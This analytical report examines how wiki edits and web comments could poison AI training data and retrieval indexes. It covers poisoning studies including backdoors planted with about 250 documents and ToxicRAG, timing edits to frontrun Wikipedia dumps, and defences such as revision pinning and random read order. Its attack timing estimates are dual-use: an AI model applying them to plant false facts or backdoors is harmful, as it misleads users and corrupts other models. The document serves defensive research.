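These limits are almost the same as those for an edit made at a random time between two Wikipedia dumps, so knowing the crawl's dates gives little advantage. If the crawler skips the page that month, it has no chance of picking up the edit. The irregular timing doesn't protect against an edit that nobody reverts, though, since the crawler will find it whenever it comes.

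### From a comment to the training text

Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, call their method HalfLife. It multiplies three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

The second applies only to pages with comments, and the third only to comments that are still there after extraction.

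The researchers first scanned 181,857 pages from a Common Crawl archive whose number matches the December 2025 crawl. They detected comments on 3.4% of them, about 6,200 pages.

The researchers replaced existing comments in the stored pages with short questions and answers of their own, without posting anything on real sites. They then ran the edited pages through the program that Olmo 3's developers had used to turn web pages into plain text. This program strips out menus and other clutter, and sometimes comments too. It kept 71.9% of the planted comments.

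Text that visitors can see may never reach the archive. Graf and colleagues also considered planting text through automated advertising, but found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 archived pages. Scripts load the advertisements after the page itself, and Common Crawl stores pages without running scripts.

The last step used Olmo 3's filters. Basic rules on matters such as length, repetition and blocked addresses let through 28.8% of the pages. Of those, 40.4% passed the tests for English, and 47.1% of the remainder scored high enough on quality. Together that makes 5.5%, and the whole chain is

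0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

(The paper's introduction gives 0.15%.)

The 5.5% depends more on the page than on the planted comment. The filters score whole pages, and a comment of about 40 words rarely changes the score much. With their original comments, 7.2% of pages passed, a difference Graf and colleagues don't consider significant. They also had a language model repeatedly reword planted comments using the filters' results as feedback, but this didn't significantly improve survival. A page in Portuguese fails the English test whatever the comment says. The 5.5% therefore can't be used as an estimate for wiki pages, since a well-written English encyclopedia article would probably pass far more often than a typical page with comments.

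The 3.4% is also uncertain, because a page that displays comments may not accept new ones. In an appendix, Graf and colleagues counted 372,883 pages with comments in 100 archive files, but only 84,429 of them, or 23%, had a comment form that people could use without an account. If the same share applied to the 3.4%, the final result would fall from 0.13% to 0.03%.

However, the two counts are inconsistent. The December crawl has about 21,600 pages per file, so 372,883 pages would be about 17% of the pages in 100 files, five times the 3.4% in the main text. Pages with open forms would make up 3.9%, so the 3.4% may be closer to the share of pages that accept comments from anyone. In that case no reduction is needed, but the paper doesn't explain the difference.

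### The comparison with Wikipedia

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% is more than Wikipedia's share of Dolma 3, the dataset used to train Olmo 3. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together make up 6.67 million of its 9.97 billion documents, or 0.067%.

The 0.13% is a share of the pages in the crawl before filtering, while the 0.067% is a share of the documents left afterwards. Olmo 3's developers cut 252.6 billion web pages to 38.8 billion with basic and language filters alone, so pages with planted comments could make up much more than 0.13% of what remained. But the developers trained on only part of Dolma 3, and Wikipedia made up a larger share of the documents in that part, 0.11%.

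Both figures are also upper limits. Reaching 0.13% would require a planted comment on every page that has comments, which is about 73 million pages, or 3.4% of the December crawl. Reaching the Wikipedia figure would require a successful edit to every article. The number of documents needed to change a model is a more practical measure.

### How many documents it takes

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the success of an attack depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the training data. About 250 were enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger phrase. Earlier research usually measured poison as a percentage of the training data, which suggested that larger datasets were harder to poison.

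The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). Each poisoned document consisted of some ordinary text, the trigger and random gibberish. After training on 250 of these documents, models of every size produced gibberish when given the trigger and wrote normally otherwise. The attack failed with 100 documents. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

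Graf and colleagues combine this threshold with their own result and estimate that someone would have to try between 100,000 and a million web pages. At exactly 0.13%, the number is a little under 200,000. But these pages are chosen at random, and only about 6,300 of them would have any comments, so far fewer comments than pages are needed, provided that the comments stay up.

Planting 250 documents through a wiki would be hard. At the 6.5% success rate estimated for Wikipedia's dumps, it would take about 3,800 timed edits, and bots and patrollers probably recognise gibberish more easily than any other kind of vandalism. Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training. When Graf and colleagues tried this, gibberish survived in 1.2% of the documents, while claims that one company or product was better than another survived in 65.3%.

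Souly and colleagues didn't test whether a model learns a false fact from 250 documents, or whether their backdoor would survive the realistic later training that turns a raw model into a chatbot. In smaller experiments with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

### What planted opinions did to models

A false statement on a wiki more closely resembles the text in Graf and colleagues' own training experiments. They wrote short passages that favoured Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. For each pair of companies, they mixed 40 passages into the training text of models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. The passages made up 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of the tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads).

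To measure the effect, they gave each model 20 new pairs of sentences that differed only in which company they favoured, and recorded how often the model gave the planted preference the higher probability. They repeated the test after instruction tuning, which is further training on example conversations. Models trained without the planted text gave the planted preference the higher probability 51% to 57% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points the planted text added.

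| Parameters | 0.001% planted, before tuning | 0.001% planted, after tuning | 0.1% planted, before tuning | 0.1% planted, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 3.1 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Instruction tuning removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. With 0.1% planted text, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift and the two largest kept less than 15%. There were so few test sentences that differences of two or three points could easily be noise.

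These passages were laid out like a conversation between a user and an assistant. Passages without user and assistant labels, which look more like wiki prose, had a similar effect before tuning. After tuning, the effect had essentially gone, with a change of 0.1 points in the 709-million-parameter model and −0.3 points in the largest.

*Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (Zhang, Rando and colleagues, 2025) had found more lasting effects. With 0.1% of the training data poisoned, three of its four attacks still had a measurable effect after later training, and a gibberish attack needed only 0.001%. The results don't necessarily conflict, since a small remaining shift can be measurable, and a backdoor with a rare trigger may be harder to train away than a general preference.

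Even the lowest dose in Graf and colleagues' experiments, 0.001%, was large compared with one wiki edit. They trained each model on about 40 tokens per parameter. The largest model's training data came to 52 billion tokens, so it included 520,000 planted tokens. At roughly 50 tokens per passage, that is about 10,000 passages, with each of the 40 texts repeated hundreds of times. The smallest model's data included only about 500 passages. This difference in number may be why the effect of a 0.001% dose grew with model size before tuning, which would fit Souly and colleagues' finding that the number of examples matters more than the percentage.

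A single edit naming a false mayor would therefore probably have no visible effect on a model of this kind. The effect might be larger than these figures suggest if the real mayor's name appears almost nowhere else, because there would be little correct text to outweigh the edit. Neither study tested an obscure fact, and the web contains far more about Boeing and Airbus than about such a mayor.

### The full chain for a wiki edit

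HalfLife has no term for time. It assumes that a comment is still on the page when the crawler arrives, although a moderator or spam filter may already have removed it. The comments that Graf and colleagues replaced had all lasted until the crawl, so the stored pages couldn't show how many others had been removed earlier. If sites removed 90% of planted comments before the crawl, the 0.13% would fall to 0.013%.

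Some planted text is on pages its publisher controls, so no outside editor can revert it. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found material in Common Crawl from one such publisher, the Pravda network, a collection of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of pieces of propaganda. This is evidence that propaganda reaches the archive, but it doesn't show how often text gets there from sites where other people can remove it.

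For a wiki edit, the chain needs at least five factors:

P(used in training) = a × s × x × k × m

Each factor is the chance that the edit passes one step, given that it has passed the earlier ones. The table lists the evidence for two routes into a training set.

| Factor | Article in a Wikipedia dump | Wiki page in Common Crawl |
|---|---|---|
| *a*: the edit goes live | No estimate | No estimate |
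| *s*: the edit is in place when a program reads the page | At least 6.5% for timed edits in 2022 | About 0.8% to 12% in the 14-day example, if the crawler reads the page |
| *x*: extraction keeps the planted text | No estimate | 71.9% for comments; no estimate for wiki text |
| *k*: the page survives filtering and the removal of duplicates | Close to 100% in Olmo 3 | 5.5% for pages with comments; no estimate for wiki pages |
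| *m*: the developers select the page for training | 64% in Olmo 3 | 33% of all web pages in Olmo 3, partly overlapping with *k* |

For the dump, *m* comes from the number of documents that Olmo 3's developers selected. *k* is inferred from the cleaning they describe, which removed markup and dropped documents of 25 words or fewer. That would leave almost every real article. If *a*, *x* and *k* were all close to 1, the result would be 0.065 × 0.64, or about 4%.

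A comment has almost the same chance once it is on a suitable page, since 0.719 × 0.055 is also about 4%. But that figure holds only if nobody removes the comment before the crawl, whereas the Wikipedia figure already accounts for reverts.

The value of *x* probably depends on where the edit is on the page. A false name in a paragraph should survive when the markup is removed, but an infobox may be removed along with it. The word "Nazism" may have been in an infobox in 2018.

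Less is known about the route through Common Crawl. It reads some wikis, since Graf and colleagues' appendix lists 1,131 pages that have comments and run on MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. The archive records when the crawler fetched each page, so researchers could match each copy to a revision and count the copies whose revisions were quickly reverted, as they could with the dumps. Most other websites don't publish a revision history. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* points out that Common Crawl as a whole has no trusted reference copy to compare pages with, and no curator who could detect malicious changes.

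Removing duplicates can accidentally correct a dataset's copy of a wiki page. Olmo 3's developers combined 104 crawls, so the same article could appear many times. Among nearly identical pages, they kept the most recently crawled one. An article with one false name is nearly identical to the correct version, so a later correct copy would normally replace it. But if the false name was on the page when it was last crawled, the false copy would replace the correct ones.

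This safeguard can miss duplicates because the developers split the data into 32 parts and compared pages only within each part. A later step removed long repeated passages and the short pieces of text between them, which might delete a planted sentence that had got through. Graf and colleagues found that removing duplicates made no difference to their comments, but their pages came from a single crawl, so no later copies could replace those pages.

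Olmo 3's separate Wikipedia collection contained only a March 2023 copy, which the developers were still using for models they described in December 2025. If that copy contained a false name and the developers selected the article, the name went into the training text, even if an editor had removed it from Wikipedia more than two years earlier.

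## What AI systems read from Wikipedia in 2026

Developers now get Wikipedia's bulk downloads on a different schedule than in 2022, and possibly from different software. According to Wikimedia Phabricator, the Wikimedia Foundation decided on 12 January 2026 to publish a new set of bulk files beside the old ones and to issue both once a month, dropping the mid-month run. Some users learned that the mid-month run had ended when the 20 January dump didn't start. An engineer conceded that the foundation should have told them first.

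AI systems can get Wikipedia text from bulk files, the Wikimedia Foundation's paid feed of every edit, crawls of the live site, pages stored by search engines, and articles that assistants fetch when someone asks a question. An edit missing from one of these sources can still reach an AI system through another.

### The new exports and the old file that stayed

The new files, MediaWiki Content File Exports, come in two versions, one with every revision of every page and one with only the current revisions. They are meant to replace two older XML files, pages-meta-history and pages-meta-current, which the Wikimedia Foundation deprecated but kept publishing. The foundation is keeping a third old file, pages-articles, which contains the current text of articles and templates but not talk pages. Many tools depend on this file, and after a user listed several bots that would need rewriting, an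 engineer replied that there was no plan to remove it. The foundation's download page describes the old XML dumps as deprecated without mentioning this exception.

The pages-articles export still comes from the older system, which in 2022 read pages one after another on a predictable schedule. Engineers have since moved that system to new infrastructure, but the planning tasks for the new exports don't describe any change in how it reads pages. For people who download pages-articles, the new design may therefore have only lengthened the wait between files.

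The monthly schedule also covers the database tables that accompany the dumps, according to a reply to The Anome, in *SQL metadata files problem*.

With fewer readings, a randomly timed edit is less likely to meet one. When there were two dumps a month, the revert times from 2021–2022 put the chance of capture between 0.7% and 11.5%. With one reading every 30 days, the limits are

lower limit: 0.11 / 30 ≈ 0.4%

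upper limit: (0.33 + 29 × 0.10) / 30 ≈ 11%

The lower limit falls by almost half, but the upper limit barely changes because it depends mainly on edits that last for weeks. Any edit that gets in now stays in the newest available file for a month, instead of 11 or 19 days.

Because the exports start on the 1st, an edit has to last past the end of a calendar month to be captured. In May 2026, a Wikimedia engineer examined about 467 million reverted edits from the whole history of all Wikimedia wikis (xcollazo, 2026, *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*). For 35% of them, the revert came in a later month than the edit. That share is three times the upper limit above.

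Vandalism probably doesn't explain most of the difference. The count includes every edit after which the page returned to an exact earlier version, even years later, and 13% of the reverts took more than a year. The 30 wikis with the highest shares are all Wiktionaries, the foundation's dictionaries, where up to 99.6% of reverts came in a later month. Large batches of bot edits are a more likely explanation for that than false text that nobody noticed. The 35% figure is therefore not an estimate for planted text, but it does suggest that very late reverts are common. The 2021–2022 series, which was based on a search for typical phrases in edit summaries, may have missed many of them.

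### One cut-off time or many

In 2022 the exports read each article at its own time. The new exports don't query the live database. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Dumps 2.0 Phase I* describes a plan in which one job puts the stream of page changes into central tables and another writes the XML files from those tables, with a delay of at most two days. One table contains every revision of every wiki, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement a new pipeline and table with reconciled historical revision data*. A second contains only the current revision of each page. Engineers update it daily, processing about 25 terabytes each time, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025).

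This design makes a single cut-off time for each wiki likely, but none of these tasks gives one. The best evidence is an early 2024 prototype described in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement an Airflow job that runs and publishes the XML dumps* (2023). Its export program required a date called "publish_until", which applied to the whole wiki. The tables also use Apache Iceberg, software that normally gives each job one fixed version of a table, however long the job runs. Neither fact proves how the live export behaves. The engineer ran the prototype only on Simple English Wikipedia, and the program has changed since.

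Different wikis may still have different cut-offs. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* (2025) describes a test of the full-history export that exported the 26 largest wikis one at a time and took about five days and 18 hours. English Wikipedia took 26 hours of that, and Wikidata more than three days. The table of current revisions keeps only one revision per page, so an export from it may use whatever is there when the wiki's turn comes. In that case, all English articles would share a cut-off, but the cut-off for German articles might be a day or more earlier or later.

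A shared cut-off would prevent faults like the duplicated articles in the February 2016 dump. Its effect on frontrunning is less clear. An outsider would no longer need to estimate each page's place in a queue, since one correct guess would work for every article. But someone who knew the day of the cut-off and not the hour would have, at best, a chance of success equal to the average of S(t) over a day, which is between 11% and 33%.

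The full-history file includes a later revert only if it was made before the cut-off. If an editor restores the mayor's real name an hour after the cut-off, the false name is the newest revision in that month's file, and the correction appears only in the next one. In January 2024, the engineer ran the prototype with the cut-off set to 1 December 2023. By then the central table probably contained weeks of later history, including reverts, but the option's name suggests that the program left all of it out. None of the tasks describes applying later reverts to an earlier copy. If the live export works the same way, the days it takes to write the files give no more protection than Mapbox's two weeks did.

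The researchers who warned Wikimedia had recommended reading articles in an unpredictable order, or allowing time for review before releasing a copy. The planning tasks don't mention either remedy or poisoning. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Production-level file export (aka dump) of MW Content in XML* (2025) gives the purpose as guaranteeing service levels and retiring the old XML export. The engineer in charge of the monthly jobs wanted simpler code and a more reliable export. Wikimedia may have responded to the warning elsewhere, but the January 2026 changes look like maintenance.

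Each export now comes with SHA-256 checksums, digital fingerprints that let a user verify the files, according to Wikimedia Phabricator's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). A matching checksum shows that the download is complete and unaltered, but it doesn't show that the text is accurate. A file that names the wrong mayor would still pass.

### Wikimedia Enterprise

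Wikimedia Enterprise, the foundation's commercial service, supplies articles as snapshots of a whole wiki, individually on demand, and through a real-time feed of changes.

The snapshots are much like dumps. Free accounts get a new one on the 1st of each month, and paying customers can get them weekly or daily, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Snapshot API*. The update starts at midnight UTC, and Wikimedia Enterprise recommends downloading between 4 and 8 a.m. but doesn't specify when it captures each article's text. Free snapshots used to come twice a month, on the 2nd and 21st, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's announcement at the time. Both of the foundation's free bulk sources therefore now refresh half as often as before.

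Snapshots can also contain a few deleted articles, which disappear only from the next snapshot. Volunteers usually delete an article when they discover that all of it is a hoax, so a customer with a free account could keep the hoax for another month. Up to 1% of articles may appear twice, and customers are advised in the documentation to keep the copy with the highest revision number. This removes vandalism if the newer copy contains the revert, but it discards the good text if the newer copy is the vandalized one.

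Each article comes with information about its reliability, including how many editors watch the page, whether editing is restricted, and a revert-risk score, which is a model's estimate of the probability that someone will undo the revision. In the documentation's sample record for the article "Squirrel", 382 people watch the page, new users can't edit it, and the latest revision has a 39% risk. Wikimedia Enterprise's *API Changelog* dates the score to May 2024 and its extension to Wikidata to April 2026. Wikidata is where someone in 2018 planted the false title that Siri repeated. Customers have to decide for themselves how much risk to accept. A low threshold would hold back many good edits, but a high one might let through a plausible change of name.

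The real-time feed includes every change, even edits that the community later hides or fixes, so a false statement enters it however briefly it stays on the wiki. In the squirrel record, the feed's time stamp is about seven seconds after the edit. By xcollazo's count, English Wikipedia alone had 174,012 edits on 15 March 2026, or about two a second. The revert arrives through the same feed, so a customer who applies every change in order should be only seconds behind Wikipedia. A customer who holds some changes for review, as Mapbox did with OpenStreetMap, could publish the false statement after receiving the revert.

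Customers who don't want a permanent connection can download files of changes every hour. Until July 2025 each file contained all changes since midnight, but each now covers a single hour. Neither the service's overview nor its changelog makes clear whether a file includes an edit made and reverted within the same hour, or only the final text.

### Crawlers, search engines and assistants

Crawlers read the live site on their own schedules. Common Crawl publishes the dates of its monthly crawls but visits individual pages irregularly. Other companies' crawlers may visit more or less often, and without their logs nobody can tell at what point in a page's history they copied it.

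Search engines' stored pages are just as hard to date from outside. In the 2018 "Nazism" case, Google's copy outlasted the revert by less than two days. If the report of the 41-minute death hoax in August 2026 is right, Google read that page at least once during those 41 minutes. But a search engine has good reason to check articles about famous people more often than those about small towns, and one case can't show how often it checks either.

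An assistant that opens an article to answer a question gets the current revision. Enterprise also provides the current revision through its on-demand service, which includes 50,000 free lookups a month, and in September 2026 it added documentation for AI agents. Suppose someone vandalises an article once every 30 days and the damage stays up for 10 minutes. A question asked at a random time has a 0.02% chance of getting the damaged text. If people ask 10,000 such questions a month, about two of them get it. The real number could be much higher, because the events that attract vandals to an article also make people ask about its subject.

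An assistant may also use both a stored copy and the live page for one answer. If it finds the article through a search engine's index and then opens the current page, the search result could contain a false sentence and the page the correct one, or the reverse. Whether the assistant detects the conflict depends on the model and its instructions.

### Copies that stay as they were

Researchers often choose an old copy of Wikipedia so that they can compare systems fairly on the same text. HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers require facts from more than one article, uses Wikipedia passages from 2017, and researchers were still working with them in 2026. Any vandalism in that copy is still there about nine years after editors reverted it on Wikipedia.

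The description of the Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikipedia XML revision history data dumps (stub-meta-history.xml.gz) from 20 April 2017* says that the foundation deletes dumps after about six months, and that the uploaders saved these so that others could reproduce research based on them. The files list every edit but don't contain the text. Copies of dumps that do include the text also keep circulating among users after Wikimedia deletes the originals, and nobody is responsible for sending those users later corrections.

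Even a copy intended for current use can stay unchanged for a long time. In April 2025 the foundation released English and French Wikipedia on Kaggle, a site for sharing machine learning datasets. Wikimedia Enterprise's *Wikipedia Kaggle Dataset using Structured Contents Snapshot* (2025) mentions one update, in May 2026, about 13 months later. The dataset includes infobox facts but leaves out references, so a user has to check Wikipedia to see whether a fact has a source.

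### How the routes compare

The table assumes that users always switch to the newest version of a copy. If they keep an old file, the damage lasts for as long as they keep it.

| Route | Refresh interval | Predictable reading time? | Shortest survival that can suffice | How long a copy can outlast the revert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New content exports | One month | The day is; the hour is unknown | Moments | About a month |
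| pages-articles dump | One month | Within about an hour in 2022; unknown now | Moments | About a month |
| Enterprise snapshots, free | One month | The day and starting time are | Moments | About a month |
| Enterprise snapshots, paid | One day or one week | The starting time is | Moments | A day or a week |
| Enterprise hourly files | One hour | Yes | Unknown for edits undone within the hour | About an hour |
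| Enterprise real-time feed | Every edit | Yes | None | Seconds, if the customer applies the revert |
| Common Crawl | Irregular | No | Moments | Unknown |
| Search engines' stored pages | Unknown | Unknown | Moments | Unknown; less than two days in the 2018 Google case |
| Assistant that opens the live page | Every request | Only if the question is | Moments | No time, unless the assistant stores the page |
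| Frozen research index | Never | The reading is over | Moments, at the time of the reading | Indefinitely |

The shortest sufficient survival hardly varies, because an edit only has to be on the page at the instant of the reading. The routes differ much more in how likely that is. For a damaging edit made at a random time, the revert times from 2021–2022 give these limits:

| Interval between readings | Chance of capture |
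|---|---|
| One hour | 35% to 47% |
| One day | 11% to 33% |
| One week | 1.6% to 13% |
| 30 days | 0.4% to 11% |

A service that reads Wikipedia hourly therefore picks up far more damage than one that reads it monthly, but also removes it sooner. An hourly service has a 17% chance of capturing an edit that lasts 10 minutes, and if it does, it keeps the false text for an average of 55 minutes after the revert. For a service that reads every 30 days, the chance is only 0.02%, but the false text remains for almost 30 days.

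Refreshing an index more often makes it more likely to capture a brief, randomly timed edit, but also removes the edit sooner. These effects roughly cancel, so the refresh rate makes little difference to how long the index contains false text. Frequent refreshes do help with edits that last for days, because the revert reaches the index within the hour instead of weeks later. They also limit the gain from a well-timed edit, which can stay in a monthly index for a month. Frequent reading is worse when an assistant saves its answers or a developer turns each new copy into training text, because every additional capture can leave false text that the next refresh won't remove.

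### When one passage is enough

Training a false statement into a model usually takes many copies of it, but one passage can be enough to mislead a system that searches an index before it answers. In September 2026, *ToxicRAG* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this by planting one passage for each of 300 questions, 100 from each of three standard collections. Each passage presented the false answer as a recent correction of what people used to believe. In the paper's example, newly found contracts supposedly show that Hugh Grant, not Greg Wise, played Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*.

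Four language models then answered the questions using the index. They gave the false answer in 86% to 91% of cases for Natural Questions and 61% to 63% for MS MARCO, both sets of real search queries, and in 74% to 80% for HotpotQA. One passage per question worked at least as well as the best older method Lu and colleagues tested under the same limit.

The indexes were tiny, though. The full Natural Questions collection has about 2.7 million passages, but the main experiment used only 115 to 127 genuine ones and added 100 planted ones, so nearly half of the index was false. The planted share was a third for HotpotQA and about 1% for MS MARCO, which had 9,139 genuine passages and the lowest success rate. Index size may not explain that lower rate, because the collections differ in other ways too, but a planted passage in a full collection would compete with many more genuine ones. The four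 models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and a stronger model might be less likely to accept a sudden correction.

A wiki edit could be more effective than these planted passages because it can remove the correct answer. Lu and colleagues allowed the attacker to add documents but not to change existing ones, so the index still contained passages with the correct answer. Someone who edits the town's article replaces the mayor's name on the page that a search is most likely to find. If no other page in the index gives the correct name, the search will return nothing that contradicts the false one. But the attacker has much less freedom with the wording, because a paragraph about disputed records and new evidence would look odd in an article on a small town, and patrollers might notice it.

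The experiment also skips the hardest step for a vandal, which is getting text into the index. Lu and colleagues assume that the attacker can do this, and explicitly leave open whether a real system would allow it. If a Wikipedia edit is made at a random time and the index refreshes monthly, the chance that the index captures the edit is at most about 11%. Even an attack that works 91% of the time once the text is in the index would then succeed in no more than about 10% of attempts. A developer needs both the capture rate and the success rate after capture to judge the risk.

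*A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorts 135 studies published up to April 2026 by the stage at which each attack or defence mainly works. Of the 64 papers on attacks, 42 focus on planting text before the system searches for anything. Only 4 of the 56 papers on defences focus on that stage, for example by tracking where a text came from or repairing the stored collection. Most of the others try to filter out bad passages during the search or limit their influence on the answer. Xu and colleagues note that such defences often rely on planted text looking unusual, and a fluent sentence with one wrong name does not look unusual.

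## Does fixing the revision close the gap?

Developers can control which version of a page a system reads, even if they can't spot a wrong name in it. Revision pinning does this by recording a revision number and a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the text. If a system pins revision 1 of the town's article, which gives the real mayor's name, it keeps using that name even if vandals later change the page.

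A program that pins revision 2 will keep using the false name. A program that pins the current revision will pin vandalism if the page is vandalised when the program reads it, and the later revert won't change the pin. The protection therefore depends on how the developer chooses the revision.

### Changed downloads and false originals

A program uses the revision number to request a specific version of the page, and the hash to check that the text it receives matches what the developer pinned. Changing even one letter produces a different hash, so the check catches a faulty download or a mirror site that has altered the page.

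*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* recommended hashes for image datasets to detect pictures swapped on expired domains. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper but objected that its attacks work only where "standard integrity protection measures are absent" and therefore expose no flaw in established security methods.

The researchers agreed about the condition, but replied that it held for every large dataset released in the past decade. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared online still had no hashes. The researchers compared the problem to SQL injection, in which an attacker slips database commands into a website's input. SQL injection also has a complete defence, but the attack still causes harm because developers don't always use that defence.

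A hash check can also reject harmless images. One of the image datasets, Conceptual Captions, had 3.3 million pictures in 2018. In 2023, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Many of the others may only have been resized or saved in another format, but a strict check would discard them all. LAION-400M, another image dataset, included hashes after the researchers' warning, but using them was optional.

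This exchange is about downloads that change after someone has approved them. Frontrunning a Wikipedia dump is different because the false text is already in the original file, so every user's check succeeds. The reviewers' objection is fair for the image attack but wrong for the Wikipedia one. The paper proposes hashes only for the image attack and timing changes for Wikipedia, but the reply to the reviewers doesn't make this distinction.

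Hashes are easier to use on a wiki than on image datasets because wikis keep their old revisions, so a program can usually fetch exactly the same text years later. The main exception is a revision that administrators have hidden or deleted, as they did with the vandalised versions of Donald Trump's article. A program that requests one of these gets no text, so the developer at least knows to check the pinned revision again.

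### Four ways to choose a revision

Suppose revision 1 of the town's article has been current for a week. At 11:50 someone saves revision 2, with the false mayor. A program reads the page at 12:00, and at 12:20 an editor restores the old text as revision 3. The table shows which revision each of four simple rules would select.

| Rule | 12:00 on the day of the edit | 12:00 the next day | 12:30 the next day |
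|---|---|---|---|
| Newest revision | 2 (false) | 3 | 3 |
| Newest revision at least a day old | 1 | 2 (false) | 3 |
| Newest revision that stood for a day | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Newest reviewed revision | 1, unless a reviewer has approved 2 | 3, if a reviewer has approved it | 3, if a reviewer has approved it |

Requiring a revision to be a day old looks cautious, but it only postpones the mistake. At noon the next day, revision 2 is 24 hours and 10 minutes old, so it qualifies. The revert is only 23 hours and 40 minutes old, so the rule ignores it. In general, the rule chooses at time *t* whatever was current at

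t − 24 hours

It is therefore exactly as likely to choose vandalism as a program that takes the newest revision is, and its copy is a day out of date. An outsider who knows the schedule can still edit the page ten minutes before the time that determines which revision is copied.

Contributors to C2 Wiki, an early wiki, noticed the same flaw when they discussed how to keep spam out of search engines. One idea in *Delayed Indexing* was to show search engines an older revision of each page. A contributor pointed out that if spam lasted past the delay, the wiki would keep showing it to Google even after someone removed it, because the cleaned-up revision would be too new.

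Standing time, which is how long a revision remained the current version of its page, is a better test than age. Revision 2 stood for only 30 minutes, so it never qualifies, however old it gets. In the 2021–2022 data, only about 10% of reverts came more than a day after the edit, so requiring a day of standing time would exclude roughly nine in ten of the damaging edits that editors eventually revert.

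The rule would not have stopped some of the cases described earlier. The article "Message" was blank for 35 hours, and "Nazism" was on the California Republicans' page for six days. Recovery can also be slow. If a false revision stands for two days before someone reverts it, the rule keeps choosing it for another day, because the corrected revision has to stand for a day too. A developer can avoid this delay by also excluding any revision that someone has since reverted.

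Busy pages cause the opposite problem, because their revisions rarely stand for a day. If a page receives λ edits a day at random times, the chance that a given revision stands for a full day is

P(stands for a day) = e^(−λ)

With one edit a day, 37% of revisions qualify. With five, fewer than 1% do, which is about one revision a month. With ten, a revision qualifies about once every six years on average. Real edits come in bursts with quiet periods between them, so the rule would work better than this in practice. But it would still work badly on the page of someone who has just died or taken office, where an old revision is most likely to be wrong.

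Choosing the newest reviewed revision avoids this by relying on a person's judgment instead of elapsed time. German Wikipedia marks reviewed revisions as "sighted", according to *Ranking of Wikipedia articles in search engines revisited* (2011). A developer could pin only those revisions. This isn't possible for most English Wikipedia articles, because its review system, Pending Changes, covers only selected pages.

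The result depends on how careful and prompt the reviewers are. A sighted revision has passed a check for vandalism, but the reviewer may not have looked up the mayor's name. When reviewers fall behind, the pin stays on an older revision. Some sites use software instead of human reviewers. On Grokipedia, the encyclopedia of AI-written articles that Elon Musk launched in 2025, a language model is supposed to review the changes that readers suggest (Lawfare, 2026), so the label "approved" doesn't mean that a person has checked the text.

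### Reading pages in random order

The 2022 study suggested two defences that Wikimedia could apply to its dumps. One was to read the articles in random order. An outsider would then know when the dump started but not when it would reach a particular page, so they would have to keep the false text in place for the whole run to be sure the dump captured it.

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* estimates that random order over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of articles. It takes 2.5 hours as the average time to detect vandalism and calculates

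1 − 2.5 / 24 ≈ 0.895

This treats every edit as if it lasted 2.5 hours, but real edits last for widely varying times. The capture formula for randomly timed edits accounts for that variation. When the order is random, the best time to make a single edit is as the dump starts. The chance of capture is then the average time edits stand, with each edit capped at 24 hours, divided by 24 hours. The 89.5% would be correct if this capped average were 2.5 hours. But even the lowest curve that fits the published shares gives an average of about 2.6 hours, and the true curve must lie above it for most of the day. The paper doesn't explain where the 2.5-hour figure comes from.

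A better estimate needs values of S(t) between the published points, which are 0.5 at 5 minutes, 0.35 at 30 minutes, 0.32 at one hour and 0.10 at one day. Because the curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, it makes sense to draw straight lines between the points on a logarithmic time scale. Between a point (*t₁*, *S₁*) and the next point (*t₂*, *S₂*), this gives

S(t) = S₁ − (S₁ − S₂) × ln(t/t₁) / ln(t₂/t₁)

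The data give no point between 0 and 5 minutes, but that stretch can contribute only 2.5 to 5 minutes to the average, so the estimate uses about 4. The four stretches then add up to

(4 + 10 + 10 + 220) / 1,440 ≈ 17%

Random order would therefore protect about 83% of articles, not 89.5%. The 83% is a new estimate from the paper's data and does not appear in the paper. The last stretch, from one hour to one day, accounts for 90% of the total, and its shape is the main uncertainty. The published points alone put the protected share between 67% and 89%.

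Random order is still worthwhile because it roughly halves the success rate, to 17%. An edit made within the hour before a predictable reading has at least a 32% chance of surviving until the program reads the article. The 17% is higher than the study's 6.5% only because the study counted every doubtful case as a failure. Spreading the readings over a week would lower the chance to between 1.6% and 13%, but articles in the same dump could then be days apart, and one might mention an election result that another lacked.

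Putting the false text back after a revert weakens the protection, and the researchers' estimate assumes that nobody uses extra accounts to do this. On the interpolated curve, a second attempt halfway through the day, after the first had been reverted, would raise the chance of capture from 17% to about 26%. The 26% figure is probably too high, because editors who have just removed a false name are likely to be watching the page.

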